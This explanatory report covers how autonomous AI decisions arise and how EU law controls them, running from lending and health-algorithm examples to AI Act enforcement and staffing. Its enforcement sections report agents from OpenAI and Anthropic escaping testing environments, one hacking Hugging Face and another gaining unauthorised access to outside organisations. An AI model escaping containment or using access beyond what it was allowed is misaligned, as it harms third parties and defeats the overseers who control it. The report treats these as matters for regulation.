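# Controlling autonomous AI decisions through education, monitoring, transparency and accountability

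## What drives an autonomous AI decision?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system makes an autonomous decision when its output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Such systems refuse loans, rank job applicants, steer cars and carry out long computer tasks in which nobody approves each step. Their decisions depend on the data they work from, their experience in training and use, and the objectives people set for them.

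Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to control autonomous AI decisions, including teaching people about AI, putting a human overseer in charge of the system, monitoring it in use, disclosing how it works, bringing in outside auditors and holding someone liable for the harm it causes. Each measure affects a particular stage of the process that produces a decision, so it helps to understand that process before judging the measures.

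### Rules, learned models and agents

The usual legal starting point is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls it the most prominent AI regulation in the world. Article 3, reproduced as it stood on 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines an AI system as one that runs on machines, works with some degree of autonomy and may show "adaptiveness" once it is in use. For "explicit or implicit objectives", the system infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

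The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define autonomy as some independence from human involvement. A system that needs a person to enter its inputs still has autonomy if no person specifies the output exactly. Adaptiveness means that the system keeps learning in use, so the same input may later give a different result. The AI Act does not require adaptiveness, so a model that stays frozen after training still qualifies. A recommendation, such as which candidate to hire, becomes a decision once an organisation applies it automatically. The same score from the same software can therefore be a recommendation at one bank and a decision at another.

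The definition leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. If a bank programs its computer to refuse every applicant below a certain income, anyone can read that rule to see why an applicant was refused. A learned model gets its rule from examples, and nobody writes that rule down beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues describe AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals over time, using outside tools, with only limited or intermittent human oversight. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act.

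The line between a fixed rule and a learned model is not always clear. The European Commission counts some systems built from human experts' encoded knowledge as AI, yet one passage of its guidelines can be read to exclude logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that turns a weighted sum of a person's attributes into a probability. A lender using a simple scorecard of that type could argue that the AI Act does not cover it, although a refused applicant would notice no difference. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Conventus Law, in *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, calls the Act's definition of AI opaque and says the guidelines make it even less clear.

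Every case involves three roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. The affected person is anyone the system's decision is about or harms. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the loan applicant is the affected person. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

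### Data

The Act separates two kinds of data that people often confuse. Developers use training data to fit a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Input data are the information the finished system receives about each case. An input error, such as a wrong income figure, harms one applicant and can be fixed by correcting the record, whereas an error in the training data affects everyone the model scores.

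*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain. The records held 59,593 applications, each with 2,409 attributes, but somebody still chose what to record and about whom. An unrecorded fact cannot help an applicant, and two people who differ only in that fact get the same score.

People also choose how to define the label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Monedo's data label a customer "bad" after at least three consecutive months of missed payments, so someone who paid two months late and then settled the debt counts as "good". A different cut-off for lateness would have produced different labels from the same customers, and so a somewhat different model.

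### Past experience

Training turns records into a model. The European Commission describes the main methods. In supervised learning, the developer pairs each input with the correct output, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. In self-supervised learning, the correct outputs come from the data itself. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions and adjusts its strategy based on scores from a reward function, without being given correct outputs.

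A lender's model typically comes from supervised learning. The training program computes a default risk for each past borrower and compares it with what that borrower did. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error, and repeats this many times. A loss function measures the error. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common choice is binary cross-entropy, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and p is the predicted risk. If the borrower defaulted, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Because confident mistakes produce large losses, training pushes the model towards probabilities that match how often borrowers actually default.

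An AI system can keep gaining experience after launch. A lender may retrain its model every few months on recent loans, and an agent may keep records of earlier tasks to consult when it gets a similar one. *From Storage to Experience (2026)*, a survey of memory in agents, distinguishes explicit experience, which people can read and edit, from implicit experience, which retraining absorbs into the model's parameters. Explicit experience is easier to control because a supervisor can open a text file of stored lessons and delete a bad one, while a lesson absorbed into the parameters has no separate line to delete.

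### Objectives, and a lender's threshold

An objective is the quantity or instruction that a system pursues. It can be a loss function, like the one above, a reward, a cut-off score or a written instruction. The European Commission calls an objective explicit when the developer encodes it directly. Observers can only deduce implicit objectives from how the system behaves, and these may arise from the training data or from interaction with the surroundings. Both kinds differ from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind for the system.

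An AI system's objective can by itself set the threshold for approving a loan. In an invented example, a system maximizes a lender's expected profit. The lender gains 100 if a borrower repays and loses 900 if the borrower defaults. For an applicant with predicted default risk p, the expected profit is 100 × (1 − p) − 900 × p, or 100 − 1,000p. The system therefore approves when p is at most 0.10. It refuses an applicant at 0.12 because the expected loss would be 20.

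If the gain is instead 150 and the loss 850, perhaps because the lender charges more interest and recovers a little more from defaulters, the expected profit becomes 150 − 1,000p and the limit moves to 0.15. Lending to the applicant at 0.12 now has an expected profit of 30, so the applicant gets the loan, even though the data, the model and the estimate of the applicant's risk are unchanged. In general, the limit equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

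The other two drivers could also have changed the decision. If the lender adds rent payments to its records and these lower the applicant's estimate from 0.12 to 0.08, the original lender, with its limit of 0.10, approves. If a bad year of defaults enters the training data and retraining raises the estimate to 0.16, both versions of the lender refuse, and the word "refused" doesn't show which driver was responsible.

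The sum includes only the lender's money. If the estimate of 0.12 is accurate, eighty-eight out of a hundred such applicants would have repaid, but the first lender rejects all hundred. The formula leaves out what those eighty-eight lose by going without a loan. The system is working as its owner specified, and a more accurate estimate would not change the result.

### What a refusal hides

Nobody will ever know who the eighty-eight are, because a refused applicant takes no loan and so cannot show that they would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the earlier decision determines whose outcome can be observed. It occurs wherever a system screens people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* gives bail as the standard illustration, since a defendant held in jail has no chance to miss a court date. *Target Recoverability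 under Selective Labels (2026)* connects the machine-learning problem to a similar one that medicine has long called verification bias, in which only the patients sent for a test have a definite diagnosis.

In a rare direct check, the lender Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, against 39% among customers accepted in the ordinary way. The company's own selection had therefore worked, up to a point. But a lender that tests a model only on accepted customers is testing it on a lower-risk group than its full pool of applicants.

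In a simulation with artificial applicants, a test that left out refused applicants estimated that about 1.4% of future approved loans would be bad, when the true share was about 21%. On Monedo's real loans, the typical error was around 3.6 percentage points, and a method that included refused applicants in the evaluation reduced it to 1.3. Correcting the model's training helped less than correcting the test. Kozodoi and colleagues describe predicting the outcomes of refused applicants as a hard problem with modest potential.

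Refusals are not arbitrary. *How Costly is Noise? (2021)* addressed the missing outcomes differently, by tracking both approved and refused applicants through their later credit reports. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan on file, and the refused ones defaulted more often across products. This is evidence that the screening carried information about risk, although default on another lender's car loan is only a proxy for default on the loan that was refused.

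The one-sidedness does the most harm during retraining, which tends to correct only the model's lenient mistakes. If the model underestimates the risk of some group of applicants, they get loans, some default, and the next round of training raises their estimates. If it instead rates people at 0.12 when their true risk is 0.07, they get no loans, so there is no new evidence to correct the estimate, and it can stay wrong for years.

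In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Ninety percent of applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has one adjustable number, which ranges from zero to some maximum. The model approves everyone when the number is zero and only group B when it is higher.

If the lender could see every outcome, training would bring the number to zero. But if the number starts anywhere above zero, the lender sees repayments only from group B, and retraining on those pushes the number straight to its maximum. The model then refuses group A with the greatest confidence its design allows, though everyone in group A would have repaid.

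This extreme case was constructed, so it doesn't show how often real lenders drift this far. Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each unseen outcome a range of plausible probabilities and training against the worst case within it. In their lending simulation, this worked almost as well as training with full information. However, it works better when the range is narrower, and somebody has to justify the range. Random approvals like Monedo's give firmer knowledge, but two thirds of the loans Monedo approved this way failed.

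### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The lender predicts the outcome it cares about, but designers often care about something that no database contains, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable substitute. The classic case, from 2019, is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

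Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who could consider enrolling them.

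The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the forecasts favoured neither group. But the scores were a poor measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This happened because costs reflect the care patients receive, which can differ from the care they need. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how sick they were.

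Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. However, the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost label and only 12.1% under the chronic-conditions label, so the latter would be less useful to an organisation that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The manufacturer's choice of cost was defensible, since the programmes aimed partly to save money.

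The manufacturer reran the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the model's prediction target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Excluding race from the inputs had not prevented the bias, because the disparity came from the quantity the model predicted.

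### The same drivers in a language-model agent

Most current agents run on a general-purpose AI model, which the Act describes as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different systems. Their decisions have the same drivers as the lender's, but in more layers, and a different company may control each layer.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across an enormous body of training text. The objective is similar to the lender's loss function, but with thousands of possible tokens instead of two outcomes. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a reward scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward is usually a proxy for what the designer wants, so it has the same weakness as the health-cost label, and training can reinforce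 behaviour that scores well but that the designer didn't want.

Written instructions also drive an AI's decisions. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to run a small vending business in its office. Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the task as stocking items that employees would want, setting prices, managing the inventory and making a profit. The lender's figures of 100 and 900 fix exactly how much of one thing is worth how much of another. Broad instructions to please customers and make money leave that trade-off to the model, which in this case sold metal cubes below cost.

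The agent also acts on its context, which is everything it receives during the task: instructions, customer messages, search results and notes from earlier work. In the Act's terms this is input data, except that other people can add to it while the agent is running. Finally, tools let the agent carry out actions. With a purchasing tool, for example, a model can place an order for live fish that it could otherwise only propose. The result of each action is added to the context and influences the next step, so a single mistaken belief may affect a long series of decisions.

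Memory gives an agent new experience, as retraining does for a lender's model, but faster. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents that looked up similar past tasks before starting a new one. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path through recorded driving scenes, and one classified attacks on computer networks. The researchers varied what each agent could add to its memory.

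| What the agent stored | Health records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (fixed examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following", in which an agent given a task that closely resembles a stored one produces output that closely resembles the stored output, including its errors. The strict filter in the last row needed an answer key, which a company would not have for new work. With the cheaper filter, the driving agent still did worse than with a fixed memory. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by present standards, so the percentages are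 dated, but the copying also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

The provider of an agent's underlying model usually controls pretraining and reinforcement learning. The provider of the finished system adds tools and standing instructions, and the deployer supplies documents, permissions and the task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what these parties know about one another's work. A deployer who finds a fault in the agent's behaviour may have no access to the training, tools or instructions that caused it.

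### Where each measure takes hold

Applied to the lender, the common control measures reach quite different parts of the process.

| Measure | What it can reach | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Education | The people who choose data and objectives, or who act on outputs | Staff learn that 0.12 is an estimate and 0.10 a business choice |
| Human oversight | The output in a single case | A loan officer approves the applicant at 0.12 |
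| Monitoring | Experience, as outcomes come in | The lender counts defaults among approved customers, but has no repayments to count among refused ones |
| Transparency | Data and objectives, by exposing them to people who can object | The applicant finds a wrong income figure and has it corrected |
| Audit | All three drivers, if the auditor gets access | An auditor compares the model's estimates with results from random approvals |
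| Liability | The objective, by changing what a mistake costs | A wrongful refusal acquires a price |

The health-care case lets us compare two of these ways to intervene, letting doctors overrule the algorithm and changing the label it predicts. Doctors could overrule the algorithm's ranking when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that Obermeyer and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors made individual decisions using a ranking based on cost, while changing the label altered the ranking itself.

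Liability can change an objective without a change to the software's design. Suppose a law made the lender pay 50 each time it refused someone who would have repaid. Refusing would then have an expected cost of 50 × (1 − p), so the lender would do better to approve whenever 150 × (1 − p) is at least 900 × p. The limit would rise from 0.10 to 150/1,050, or about 0.14, and the applicant at 0.12 would get the loan. But to collect the 50, a refused applicant would have to prove that they would have repaid, and the refusal prevented them from producing that evidence. The closest substitute is a sample of random approvals like Monedo's, which the lender would have to pay for and would keep in its own files.

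## What makes a control measure enforceable, and who enforces it?

A law that charged the lender 50 for every wrongful refusal would change nothing if nobody could collect the money. Enforcement depends on five conditions. The rule must name who owes the duty, and it must set a standard that lets an outsider tell compliance from breach. Evidence of a breach must exist and be obtainable by someone outside the company. An enforcer must have the legal powers and staff to act on that evidence. The consequence must outweigh what the company gained by breaking the rule.

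Suppose a rule told the lender to "treat every applicant fairly". That names a duty-holder, but the lender and a refused applicant could argue for years about what "fairly" means. A rule to "keep the inputs, score and cut-off for each automated refusal for two years, and hand them over within ten days of a request" would be far easier to enforce, because it is clear whether the file arrived on time. But it would also demand much less, since a lender could keep perfect records while turning away eighty-eight good borrowers in every hundred. Rules that are easy to enforce tend to be about documents, because documents are what an inspector can check.

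### Legal and technical enforcement

Suppose a country wants a loan officer to look at every loan refusal. It can pass a law requiring this, which is legally enforceable because an authority can prove that a bank skipped the review and fine it. Alternatively, the bank's software can enforce a restriction technically by holding back each refusal letter until an officer has opened the file and pressed a button.

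The software lock covers every case, needs no inspector and acts before anyone suffers harm. But it guarantees only that an officer presses the button, and a busy officer can do that without reading the file. Whoever built the lock can also remove it, and technical restrictions such as locks and testing environments can fail. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes how an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

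A law can also require a technical restriction. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by an Irish law firm, explains that the ability to produce such images does not by itself put a provider in breach. The ban applies if the provider intends that use, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

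An inspector can test whether a filter blocks a given request, but it takes a legal judgement to decide whether a filter that stops 99% of attempts is "adequate", and the provider and the authority may well disagree.

### The arithmetic of a fine

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company €1 million, and that breaking it carries a 2% chance of a €15 million fine. The expected fine is 0.02 × €15 million, or €300,000, so a company that cares only about money will break the rule and save €700,000 on average. Compliance becomes cheaper only if the chance of a fine rises above about 6.7%, or if the chance stays at 2% and the fine exceeds €50 million.

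The 2% is the product of three chances. The authority might examine one company in five, obtain the decisive evidence half the time, and win only one case in five because the standard is vague. That gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02. If a clearer standard let the authority win 70% of its cases, the overall chance would rise to 7% and the expected fine to €1.05 million. Compliance would then be cheaper, with no extra inspectors and no increase in the fine itself. If any of the three chances is zero, the expected fine is also zero, however large the fine.

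For most breaches, the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €60 million. With a 2% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is €1.2 million, more than the cost of compliance in the example.

For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A firm with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000, so even if it were sure to be fined, it would pay less than it would for a €1 million compliance programme. The Act also lets smaller firms simplify their paperwork, which lowers the cost of complying, but a fine of that size may still not persuade them to comply. An order to take a product off the market might, especially if it is the firm's only product.

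These calculations apply if the authority imposes the maximum fine and the company considers only expected cost. A lower fine would weaken the deterrent, while bad publicity or the loss of a large customer would strengthen it.

### What the AI Act requires, and since when

The Act's duties take effect in stages. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of them and added others.

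| Applies from | Duty | Highest fine for larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | No manipulative techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, or emotion recognition at work and in education, with limited exceptions | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose AI models document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | €15 million or 3%, with fines possible only since 2 August 2026 |
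| 2 August 2026 | Companies tell people when they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content and disclose deepfakes | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 December 2026 | No AI systems for non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | €35 million or 7% |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement | €15 million or 3% |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | €15 million or 3% |

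Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. As an exception to the other dates, providers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

The duty to identify a chatbot largely meets the five conditions. It falls on the provider, and anyone can collect evidence by opening the chatbot and looking for the notice. The standard has a weakness, because no notice is required where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls obviousness a vague and relative concept in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Still, most cases will be easy to settle.

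The notice may have limited effect. Lena-Maria Böswald, of the policy research group Interface, told Soares that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. A notice also does not change the data, experience or objectives behind a decision.

The high-risk rules cover much more of the process that produces a decision. They address problems including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency, according to the text of the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026). The EU has postponed these rules, which are the ones that matter most to a loan applicant or a job seeker.

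### The argument over the delay

The high-risk rules for lending and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and the postponement became law six days before the deadline.

One official reason for the amendment is that neither the technical standards, which translate the Act's broad requirements into detailed ones, nor the national authorities that will apply them were ready on time. According to the Council's text, these delays jeopardised the rules' effective application and risked significantly increasing costs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment as published, adds that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

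Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, makes the same case from the companies' side in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026). He argues that the legislation is very broad and defines outcomes, while the standards should give organisations a clear list of what they must do to comply. A bank that built its compliance system in early 2026 would have had to guess what that list would contain, and might have had to pay for the work twice. If the bank was in a country without a working authority, nobody would have checked the system.

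But the delay harms different people from those who gain the time. If an automated system refuses someone a loan in early 2027, the high-risk rules will not protect them. Some systems will also be exempt for much longer than sixteen months. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, further units of the same type and model stay exempt from the high-risk rules unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender's system has no such final date.

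That exemption predates the delay, but the delay gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. The Legal 500 reminds companies considering an early launch that a significant design change later would bring the system under the rules. The Council's text does not make clear whether routine retraining on new loans counts as such a change. The answer could determine whether the rules ever apply to a lender that retrains every few months.

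The standards may also provide less clarity than companies hope. Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the fourth quarter of 2026. The accuracy standard sets out metrics and measurement methods, but no minimum accuracy for selling a system. A provider could follow it, report an error rate of 8% and still not know whether that is lawful. Members of the committee that writes the standards come largely from industry, partly because academics and civil-society groups lack the resources to take part. Companies therefore help to write the standards whose delay postponed the companies' own duties, though this doesn't prove that anyone stalled.

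The new dates are at least fixed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the original proposal, which made the start of the high-risk duties conditional on the readiness of standards. Lawmakers dropped that condition, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another postponement. The missing standards and authorities were a good reason to wait, but a much weaker reason to exempt every system launched in the meantime for as long as its design stays the same.

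### Which systems count as high-risk

The provider initially decides whether its own system is high-risk. It usually also works out which duties follow and checks that it has met them. The Act requires no approval from a regulator before sale, and only some systems need an assessment by an outside body. An authority can later examine a system that its provider classified as lower-risk, but it first has to notice the system.

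Classification is often hard even for an honest provider. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which did not fit clearly into any risk category. They give the example of an agent that trains employees on the job. The Act lists vocational training among its high-risk areas, but it is unclear whether a company that trains its own staff counts as a training institution. Another agent might analyse leasing contracts, which is a routine office task, but if someone uses it in a lawsuit, its work starts to resemble weighing evidence for a court.

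The European Commission's draft guidelines on these questions were not yet final in November 2026. Under the draft, a company would not avoid the high-risk label just by putting a person into the decision process, or by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms while promoting them in its marketing. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, if the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

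According to Gardhouse and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act base their heavier duties on characteristics of the developer rather than the risk category of a model or system. This avoids much of the argument over classification, because it is easier to show that a company is large than that its product is dangerous. But both laws cover only large developers, so a small company could release a highly capable agent without having those duties.

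### The AI Office and the national authorities

The EU divides enforcement among several bodies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It alone is also responsible for most AI systems built on a model developed by the system's provider or another company in the same group, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products meet safety law, supervise most other AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

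Under this division, a national authority supervises a credit-scoring system that a software firm sells to a bank, while the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. If a start-up builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model, the national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. When the agent rejects candidates for bad reasons, the fault may lie in the agent or the model, and neither authority oversees both.

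The amendment tries to reduce these gaps. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office can supervise, the Office must reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it won't. When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, that company becomes its provider, and the amendment also spells out what information, technical access and help the original provider owes it. An original provider that withholds these can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

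### Getting the evidence

The authorities have wide investigative powers on paper. National authorities can demand full access to documentation and datasets and, under certain conditions, source code. They can also inspect premises without warning, and acquire products and reverse-engineer them. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself, inspect sites and impose recurring penalty payments until a company complies. If a company refuses entry, the European Commission cannot use physical force itself and has to call on national authorities.

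A regulator usually begins with a request for information, and the legal force of that request varies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the AI Office. If the Office requests information by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete reply. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require any documents it needs to check compliance and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

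The fines give a company a financial reason to mislead the authority. Under the general penalty rules that Mondaq sets out, a false or incomplete answer costs at most €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while breach of a high-risk duty costs up to €15 million or 3%. If a company with a turnover of €1 billion has breached such a duty, and an honest answer leads to the maximum fine, it pays €30 million. A false answer costs it €40 million if the authority discovers both the lie and the breach, and nothing if it doesn't. Lying therefore costs less on average unless the chance of discovery exceeds 75%. Inspections and access to source code matter because they let an authority find evidence that a company would prefer not to supply.

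Outsiders can also supply evidence. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A panel of independent scientists can send the office formal alerts about risks.

Affected people have fewer options of their own. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that individuals cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself (they have no "private right of action"), although they can sue under other EU laws when a company violates their rights. But the European Commission said people can complain to the authorities about breaches of the December 2026 ban or enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile, and a court may have to settle what an individual can do. The public depends on the authorities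 to enforce most duties, and the authorities have limited staff.

### Staff and pay

In July 2026 a European Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees in six teams, up from a reported 125 in late 2025. Only two teams, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38), deal directly with enforcement. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees for the new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

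Outside recommendations for staffing are considerably higher. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the duties of general-purpose model providers, proposed 100 people for the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Staffing at national authorities is harder to assess because many member states were still deciding in 2026 how to structure them. A German draft law provided for 100 posts.

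Hiring more people will be difficult at the salaries on offer. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for technical staff, converted into US dollars.

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

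The salary ranges come from different kinds of sources, including official pay scales and websites where employees report their pay, so small differences mean little. But the top of the AI Office's range is below the bottom of the British institute's, even though both are public employers. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities add to the problem. The AI Office also has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power to test the largest models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

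A small staff can still enforce the law if it chooses its targets well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident. That would be a sensible use of about seventy people, but it wouldn't help with credit scoring or recruitment, where there are many systems and the national authorities will have to find them.

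The Code of Practice often calls for providers to choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", and to justify the choice. This wording adds to the Office's workload, because an official who challenges a choice needs enough technical knowledge to show that a better measure was available. Vague standards therefore require more expert staff, whom the Office finds hardest to recruit.

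### The first cases

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. The duty to publish such a summary had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not fine anyone who ignored it.

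That summer's escapes presented a harder case. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but could not independently verify, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed, without naming the companies, that the Office had sent requests on such matters.

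The models' developers are known, and both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. The dispute is over whether the Act applied. It exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that it does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official took a middle position, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

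The Act gives that reading some support because it imposes at least one duty before a model goes on sale. A provider must notify the AI Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the category for the most powerful models. But this duty does not require the provider to contain the model during tests. If a court rejected the official's view, the AI Office would have little to enforce against an agent that causes even serious damage before release.

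In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources suggested another way around the research exemption, which was to treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Those requests had not led to any fines.

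The European Commission has acted more readily under its older digital laws. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the AI tool Grok. It used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. On 2 December, the day the AI Act's ban on such systems took effect, it used the Digital Services Act again to question Apple, Google and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. One app store can remove hundreds of apps, so this may stop more of them than pursuing each developer would.

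Large fines also have political consequences. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Most of the leading model developers are American, so a regulator may hesitate even when it has a strong case. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years. After four months, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic.

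## Does educating people improve AI decisions?

Training staff was one of the first things the AI Act required of companies. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, almost three years before the rules on credit scoring and recruitment take effect. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Education can improve a decision only if someone's ignorance made it worse and that person can change the decision.

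### Who would have to learn what

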